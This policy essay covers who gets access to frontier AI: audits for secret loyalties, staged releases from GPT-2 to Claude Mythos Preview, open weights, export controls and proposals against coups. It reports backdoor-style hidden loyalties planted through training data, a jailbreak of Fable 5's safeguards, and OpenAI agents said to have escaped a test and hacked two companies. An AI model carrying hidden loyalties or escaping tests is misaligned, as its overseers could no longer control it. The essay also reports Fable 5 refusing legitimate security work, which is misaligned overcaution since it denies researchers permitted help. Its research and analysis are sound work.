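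Examining the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could pick out suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3% of it, though it became less accurate as they grew rarer. Lamerton and Roger also describe an earlier contest in which auditors recovered hidden objectives by studying a model's internals, but never by asking it directly.

These were fairly small models with deliberately narrow loyalties. A loyalty useful for a coup might have to affect many kinds of decisions, which would give auditors more chances to notice it. But a company leader with much better AI engineers might hide it better. The experiments suggest that auditors need access to a model's training data and internal workings. Only the developer can provide that access, and its leaders may be the people under suspicion.

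### Why a seizure of power is harder to study

Researchers can learn something about misuse by testing one part of an attack. If a plan requires someone to obtain materials, master a laboratory method and release a virus, it can't succeed more often than its hardest step. A trial in which 5% of novices master the method therefore suggests that at most about 5% of similar novices could complete the plan under similar conditions. Researchers can also add missing parts to a test later. AISI plans a version of Zero Energy in which the attacker starts outside the network, and it could also add a security team inside the network.

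A takeover also has steps, but testing one doesn't limit the whole plan in the same way. If a company's public model refuses to help, an outsider can look for a more compliant one, and the company's own leaders can retrain it. Hall points out that no conversation with the public version would reveal that the leaders can do this. High refusal rates are therefore reassuring about ordinary users, but they are little evidence about the insiders in the most worrying scenarios.

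The other steps depend on how people and institutions act, including whether soldiers refuse an order and whether anyone enforces a court's ruling. Nobody can repeat these steps in a real country the way AISI can reset a network and attack it twelve times. Officials could rehearse a crisis and might discover, for example, that nobody has the authority to inspect a military AI system. But a rehearsal can't show what a real general would do, because a volunteer playing one doesn't risk prison for disobeying.

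Policy can be distorted when one risk has been measured and another has not. A government deciding whether to limit a model to a few approved users can look up how often the model breaks into a test network and what each attempt costs, but it has no comparable figure for the chance that an approved user or the developer will use the model to take power.

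## What happened when AI developers restricted or released their models

AI developers have to decide who can use their models without having good figures for the risks of misuse or of control by a few people. OpenAI's founders worried about both risks in 2015, before they had built anything likely to be misused.

### OpenAI's promise and its founders' emails

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that came out during a legal fight between the two men. A month later Altman suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it to empower individuals. But where the right use wasn't obvious, a group of five people would decide, including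 himself, Musk and Bill Gates.

When it launched that December, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted the statement the same day, but with the ending "as is possible safely". If that was the original wording, the statement allowed OpenAI to withhold work for safety reasons.

The founders were more explicit in private. In January 2016 a critic pointed Musk to Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which compared OpenAI's plan to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He argued that if AI suddenly improved very fast and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming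 amount of hardware. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever still favoured sharing everything in the short term, because it helped with recruitment.

Two months later, Greg Brockman, another founder, argued for spreading AI. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. His argument is more compatible with Sutskever's than it first seems, because it depends on the agents being roughly equal, and Sutskever was worried about one of them having far more hardware than the rest.

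By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they began planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. He expected his control to shrink quickly to about a quarter of the influence as the board grew. But that September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the structure would still let him end up with "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, even though he said he didn't want it. They added that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Musk ended the talks the same day and left the following February.

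OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to choose ones that made him look bad. But the same message also contains doubts about Altman's motives, including why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The message is good evidence that people inside a leading laboratory took the idea of a takeover by its leader seriously long before AI could have made one possible.

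### GPT-2 and the turn to closed models

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of coherent English but sometimes described fires burning under water. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei, that people might use the model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released only the smallest of four versions and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

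Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that during the nine months, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to GPT-2 so that they could study misuse. One, the Middlebury Institute, retrained the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Another, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the large and full versions as a reason to release the full one, since it added little to the danger of what was already public.

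OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation campaigns. It found some talk about misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press covered the decision to withhold it, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. Announcing that decision may therefore have drawn attention to the danger it was meant to reduce. The monitoring could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

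By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. A student in Munich decided not to publish his replica after talking to other researchers, but students at Brown University published theirs. As with fission in 1939, one group's decision to publish was enough to end the restriction, which had delayed the model's spread by months at most.

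GPT-2 was probably not very useful to criminals, since few seem to have used it even after anyone could download it. The lack of visible misuse therefore doesn't show that the delay worked. Still, the delay had few downsides, and it gave researchers practice in studying a model before its release.

Staged releases can also fail because a model's weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

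OpenAI later stopped publishing the weights of its best models and sold access to them instead. Other American companies generally do the same, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) answered that its mission had never meant giving AGI away, and that hundreds of millions of people were using a free version of its product.

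Free access spreads the benefits of AI, but it doesn't provide the check that Brockman described, because people who use a company's service have no independent copy of the model to counter the company's own. Money was also a reason to close the models, alongside fear of misuse, because a company that needs billions of dollars from investors can't easily give its main product away.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

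On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at hacking. Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The main worry was its ability to exploit flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working attack tools and combine them into a complete break-in.

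Anthropic had first tested the model with an even smaller group. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities, called the feedback "overwhelmingly clear". The company planned to develop stronger safeguards first on its Opus models, which were weaker, so a mistake would matter less.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million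 to groups that secure open-source software.

All eleven were American, and the European Union was the most obvious absence. The Decoder reported that Britain was already testing the model while European authorities had almost no insight into it. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) adds that Anthropic briefed the Bank of England but gave the European Central Bank no equivalent briefing, and that the European Commission still had no access on 28 April. In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access. For about two months, Anthropic, a private American company, decided which governments could examine a tool that might threaten their banks and hospitals.

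| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch | The public gets Fable 5; selected partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners | No customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public again |
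| 21 August | Mythos 5 joins a code-scanning product | Business customers, who see results but can't instruct the model |
| November | Mythos 5.2 launches | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

#### What defenders gained

After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the newer model may not account for the whole difference.

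In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the outside research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and was more cautious. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, Mythos Preview was a bigger advance for attackers than for the defenders using it to search their code. That was a good reason to restrict the model, but it also means that defenders could have done some of this searching with models already on sale.

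Repairing the flaws turned out to be much harder than finding them. Anthropic had the model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

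*The 530 include some reports that nobody had checked first, at the maintainers' request.*

By then, maintainers had repaired only 14% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. This was partly due to timing, since they usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, so a maintainer who fixed them one at a time would repair about 13 in a six-month head start.

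Companies that own their code did better. Customers of another Anthropic product used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Giving more defenders the best model may therefore help less than giving maintainers money and staff. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but credits pay for AI, not staff.

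That announcement also described a kind of access between an open service and a closed one. Customers submit code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. This gives them much of the defensive benefit and little of the offensive ability. They remain just as dependent on Anthropic, which still decides what they may receive.

#### How long the lead lasted

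In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. OpenAI was already close. In the AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated company network, its GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's original result after about a month, though a newer version of Mythos Preview was still ahead.

Anthropic's own position also changed quickly. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with broad safeguards. The model refused security work that could help either attackers or defenders, and passed some requests to a weaker model. These limits made a general release possible, but they also stopped honest security researchers from using the model for some of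 their work.

The release lasted three days. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the order didn't explain the security concern in detail.

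The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes Anthropic as replying that the ability involved was "relatively simple" and already available in other public models, including GPT-5.5. If so, the order kept little from attackers while cutting off millions of ordinary users. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

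By November access had become wider and cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price about two-thirds below that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had replaced its short list of partners with a standing system for vetting customers. The company writes the rules, but the American government can overrule them within hours, as it showed in June.

### Kimi K3 and the fight over open weights

Nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, and it published the weights about ten days later. On 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, meaning that it had trained a model on Fable's answers. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if the government confirmed the theft, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Moonshot denied the accusation, according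 to TechRadar.

The dates give Moonshot some support, since Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared. Moonshot could have collected a lot of Fable 5's answers in that time, but it could hardly have built most of a frontier model from them. If distillation did help, some of a closed model's abilities leaked through the same service that was supposed to contain them.

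On 24 July, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter asking American policymakers to support open weights, according to Fortune (2026). The letter had about 25 signatories at first, including Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and the French developer Mistral. Amazon, Google and OpenAI joined within days. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and thought the shutdown of Fable 5 gave them good reason to fear restrictions.

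Their arguments were about security as well as business:

- Open-source software now runs most of the internet, and the American military depends on it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) credits this shared foundation with helping generations of engineers and entrepreneurs.
- Closed models are not automatically safe, since outsiders can break into them or misuse them.
- Learning from existing technology is a normal part of innovation. Microsoft's page for the letter accepts that unlawful copying of closed models is a problem, but recommends narrow legal remedies for it instead of broad limits on the techniques.
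- Open models strengthen competition and help the United States to lead.

The first argument is weaker for AI than for ordinary software. Maintainers of an open-source program can fix a flaw and send the fix to users. But an update can't remove a dangerous ability from an open-weight model, because anyone who wants the ability will keep the old version. The second argument is stronger, and the Stable Diffusion leak supports it, but a closed model that might leak is still harder to get than one anyone can download.

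Many signatories would also profit. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. At least eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners signed too, going by the names in Caixin Global and in SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026). A company can accept that one developer should hold back one model and still oppose legal restrictions on open weights. But the partners' signatures suggest that the companies best placed to judge Mythos Preview's hacking ability did not think it justified such restrictions.

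#### Whether open weights spread power

The debate was also about who would end up in charge. Altman warned about authoritarianism, and Amodei replied that open weights shift power to whoever has the most computing resources.

K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, illustrates Amodei's point. Even at half a byte per parameter, storing the model takes 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university or a criminal gang could afford those chips, but could run the model for only a few users at a time. A company with 100 times as many chips could run roughly 100 times as many copies and use them for research, persuasion or hacking. Sutskever had made a similar point about hardware in 2016.

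Amodei's reply is a good objection to the idea that publishing weights makes everyone equal, but a weaker argument for keeping them closed. The developer of a closed model usually has both the model and a great deal of computing power, while everyone else has neither. Publishing the weights removes only the first advantage. Power then moves from AI developers towards cloud companies and governments with large data centres, which may be good or bad depending on who they are. People with a few chips also gain, because they can keep using the model even if a government or company wants them to stop. Amodei's company sells closed models and Nvidia sells chips, so both have a financial interest in the debate.

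### How far behind open models are

The value of restricting a model depends on how soon anyone can download a similar one. Researchers estimate this delay by checking how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score on a set of tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) with best public closed models, on general tests | About 3 months |
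| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model (Amazon's Ergo), on the same tests | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open with closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

*Sebastian Raschka's figures come from* How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models? *and Epoch AI's from* Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.*

The gap in hacking, which matters more for misuse, is about twice as long as the gap in general ability. The AI Security Institute's estimate of four to six months falls in between. These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the people who run the leading companies are further ahead of the public than the table shows, and a short gap among public models is less reassuring about power concentration.

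If Epoch AI's estimate holds for Mythos Preview, open models would reach similar hacking ability in October or November 2026. This date is rough because the estimated gap is an average and Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

Attacks did increase that autumn. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a 24 November report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

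The rise in attacks does not prove that open weights are too dangerous. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers who succeed with familiar methods don't need a model as good as Mythos Preview. The rise also began slightly before attackers would have had such a model, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

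The developer of a closed model can vet its customers, but a customer can resell access to people the developer hasn't vetted. The developer then has to detect that someone else is using an approved account, and can close the account once it does. Developers can't cut off users of an open model this way, so once the weights are released, defenders can rely only on better security.

### Governments as gatekeepers

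Governments can also act earlier, by controlling the chips that developers need for their next model. American export controls already limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to use advanced chips in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

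The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Since Moonshot makes the best open model, the rule could widen the gap between open and closed models everywhere. A wider gap would give defenders longer to prepare for each new ability, but it would also extend American companies' lead and make people in other countries depend on them more. The models Moonshot has already published would stay in circulation.

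#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic have also argued over what the American government may do with AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. These uses are close to what a head of government would need in the coup scenarios, where machines replace people who might disobey. The Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both uses.

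On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label normally applies to suppliers that might sabotage the military on behalf of a foreign opponent. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

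Anthropic sued in two courts over the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* and CGTN (2026) report that in March one judge blocked the government from acting on the label, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it. After the second ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

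In August the first judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the label was unlawful. She wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. A week later, an official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon planned to stop by the end of September.

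Blanche had a point. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an army can't ask a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. But the Pentagon could have respected that principle by choosing another supplier. Trying to punish the company went further, because it showed other developers that they might also be punished for refusing.

The courts partly restrained the government, but they took six months to rule on the label itself, and the Pentagon got AI without Anthropic's limits from other companies. Competition between developers can stop one company from dominating a government, but here it also helped the government get around a company that refused.

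A developer may not know how an army uses its model, in which case it can't tell whether the army is keeping to the conditions in its contract. During the war on Iran that began on 28 February, the American military selected targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

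### What would have happened otherwise

This record is fairly good evidence of how soon rivals matched a restricted model, how long repairs took, and how fast a government could cut off a service. It can't show whether there would have been more or fewer attacks if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because no country had such a release to use as a comparison.

Comparing the number of attacks before and after a decision to restrict or release a model can mislead. Suppose, hypothetically, that there were 1,000 serious attacks in one year and that better AI would have raised the total to 1,500 the next. A restriction that prevented a fifth of those 1,500 attacks would leave 1,200. Observers would see attacks rise by 20% and might conclude that the restriction had failed, although it had prevented 300 attacks.

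The organisations that joined Glasswing in June instead of April are probably the closest thing to a comparison group. Researchers could check whether the earlier partners suffered fewer break-ins during those two months. However, Anthropic chose its first partners because they were unusually important, and they probably already had better security teams. The later group also benefited from the early work, since everyone who installs a Firefox update is safer when Mozilla repairs the browser. This shared benefit would make the comparison understate what the programme achieved.

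The 19 days without Fable 5 in June are even less useful as an experiment, because the period was short and attackers could use GPT-5.5 or an open model instead.

Some effects of restricting or releasing a model are easier to observe than others. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker using an open model may make the news, but nobody reports the attack that a restriction prevented, or the flaw that a small European company would have fixed if it had been allowed to use Mythos Preview. People who look only at known incidents will therefore tend to underestimate both the benefits and the costs of restricting a model.

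The record contains the least evidence about concentrated power. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks and didn't try to seize power, but its lead was small and the model couldn't have replaced an army or a civil service. The American atomic monopoly is weak evidence for similar reasons. A company or government with a longer lead and a much more capable model would face a temptation to seize power that nobody has faced yet.

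## Proposals for dividing access among rivals or slowing everyone

The six main proposals for controlling frontier AI rest partly on guesses about whom to trust, and they differ in who could stop those in control if they proved untrustworthy. Governments could combine several of them. Dario Amodei, for example, wants a coalition of democracies along with outside testing and slower development.

### One national or international project

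A government could merge its country's frontier AI companies into a single project, or several governments could run one together. Such a project could pause to fix a dangerous model without a domestic rival overtaking it, and it would have only one set of weights to guard.

But the leaders of a single project would have exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought considers coups significantly more likely if there is only one frontier project, and advises governments not to centralise AI unless this is needed to reduce other risks. A national project would also leave the race between countries unchanged. An international project might end that race, but governments would first have to agree on who runs it, and they failed to agree on this for atomic energy when they negotiated over the Baruch Plan.

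Forethought wants governments that centralise anyway to "coup-proof" the project. One way would be to divide control of the best model among several people. Suppose the model runs at full power only if at least four of seven council members approve, and each member independently has a 10% chance of being willing to help with a coup. The chance that at least four are willing is about 0.3%, compared with 10% for a single director. That protection depends on the members being independent, so a council whose members the president can replace at will is hardly safer than the president alone. Members chosen by different countries would be harder to replace, though they might take longer to approve an urgent defence.

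### A coalition of democracies with a lead

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies build AI together and stay ahead of autocracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and help defend each other. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that every country eventually would.

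He thinks a lead in AI could bring a large military advantage. If AI amounted to a country of 100 million geniuses, its owner could assign 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to weapons design. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If someone is going to have that advantage, he would prefer it to be governments that answer to voters and courts.

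Democratic governments could abuse advanced AI too, so Amodei proposes that members accept limits at home. They would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and judges or a legal panel might control an off switch for those used abroad. Officials could no longer buy bulk data about citizens from private companies. AI companies would submit their largest models to outside testing, and the government could block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

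The coalition's main weakness is that its other members could do little to discipline the United States, whose companies make the best models. If an American president broke the rules, they could protest, but they would lose access to American AI if they left. Amodei's safeguards rely mostly on each country's own institutions, and American institutions protect Americans from their president better than they protect anyone else.

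The lead is also much shorter than three years. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A lead that short would give little military advantage unless an intelligence explosion made each month count for much more. Chips can also get past export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes fears that Nvidia's most advanced chips have already reached Beijing, and Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten the controls.

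Countries outside the coalition would have strong reasons to race or spy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which attacked Amodei's ideas as a way to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei answers that outsiders can join. But autocrats would have to give up AI-powered repression to do so, so the offer would appeal least to the governments that worry the coalition most.

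### Several developers, with equal AI for the people who check them

A country could instead keep several rival developers and give the institutions that oversee them equally good AI. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders, which could include the legislature, the courts, auditors and opposition parties. A parliamentary committee could use a frontier model to examine the software in military robots, and an opposition party could test whether the tax office's AI audits the party's donors more often than it audits others.

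Forethought combines this with other precautions:

- Developers would train their models to refuse to help with coups, and write the same limit into government contracts.
- AI systems that do research would refuse to insert secret loyalties, and auditors would look for such loyalties in models, training data and code.
- Security would be strong enough to stop senior executives from obtaining a copy without safeguards.
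- Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person would direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Dean Ball's essay gives a broader argument for dividing power this way. He thinks power is spread too widely if any malicious person can easily harm thousands of people, and too narrowly if a single company or an oligopoly controls the economy. The founders of the United States tried to avoid both extremes by setting ambitious people against one another. Ball wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, but he also wants any high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. He concedes that his principles conflict, and he has not yet proposed institutions to apply them.

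Giving more groups copies of a model also creates more chances for misuse and theft. An opposition party's computers are probably much easier to break into than an AI company's. A developer could reduce this risk by offering overseers a monitored service instead of the weights, but it could then see what its own auditors were investigating. Overseers could avoid that by using a rival developer's model or by running a copy on their own secure computers. They would also need enough computing power, since a court running ten copies of a model would struggle to check a ministry running a million.

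Amodei proposes a narrower version of the same idea, in which anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would help a small business fight an unfair fine without giving it a permanent copy of a dangerous model. It would not help against actions the government keeps secret.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It replies that a leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as oversight by other parts of government, and that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards while they don't know who will benefit from a coup. That reason is strongest before anyone has a clear opportunity to seize power, so countries would have to set up the safeguards early.

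### Defenders first, then everyone

Helen Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", and argues that it can't last forever because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Under differential access, developers use that time by giving a new capability to defenders first and everyone else later, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

This avoids a permanent choice between misuse and monopoly. A company with six months of exclusive access has less time to build up power than one that keeps its best models indefinitely. In July 2026, Altman made the related suggestion that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

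Few people can check the developer during the buffer, although the developer can watch what the defenders do with the model. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview. Officials apparently feared that the model would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. A bank or hospital might therefore have had to wait for access partly because officials wanted the computing power.

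The White House had no specific legal authority for this request, and Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Congress could make it less arbitrary by passing a law that sets the order in which groups get access, for instance hospitals and power companies before intelligence agencies, and a date on which access widens unless the regulator justifies an extension. Widening access on a fixed date would still be dangerous if defenders weren't ready, and they might never be ready for a tool that designs new viruses.

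### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that no great power will let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. If one state tries, others will sabotage it. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalate to bombing its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state keeps its own AI, and fear of sabotage is supposed to stop any of them from trying to dominate the others.

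Deterrence doesn't require states to trust each other or sign an agreement, which is a big advantage over an international project. It might also make a treaty more attractive, since a state may prefer being inspected to being sabotaged.

States would find it hard to know when to act, because a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that leads to next year's office assistant, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival came to dominate it, and that sabotage would certainly work but would provoke retaliation causing 5 units. The state gains by sabotaging any project with more than a 5% chance of leading to dominance, which might include ordinary commercial ones. If retaliation would cause 60 units instead, the state should tolerate any project with less than a 60% chance, and its threat of sabotage won't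 deter much. Rivals who misjudge how much harm each other expects could start a war by mistake or act too late to prevent a takeover.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states declare in advance what they would treat as a provocation, and that they build data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the danger of an accidental war and the number of deaths if one began. But a state that knows exactly what its rivals would treat as a provocation can do anything short of that, and an intelligence explosion lasting a few weeks might leave too little time to respond.

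Threats against data centres also do not deter terrorists, so the paper adds tight controls on chips and model weights. Deterrence does not protect people from their own government either. A head of government could use the danger of foreign sabotage to justify putting all of the country's AI under military guard, which would bring back the problems of a single project.

### Pacing, and bans until developers show that AI is safe

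Pacing AI development became a major political issue in July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a one-sentence statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reproduces the sentence, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. That is more cautious than the call for a slowdown it is often described as. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers, and Willison (2026) later put the total at 1,324. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. The main reason for acting early, given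 in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that companies and governments won't be able to coordinate in a crisis if they haven't prepared.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown that September. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that current models are far more informative. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democracies agree on limits and then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

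Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump did not. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

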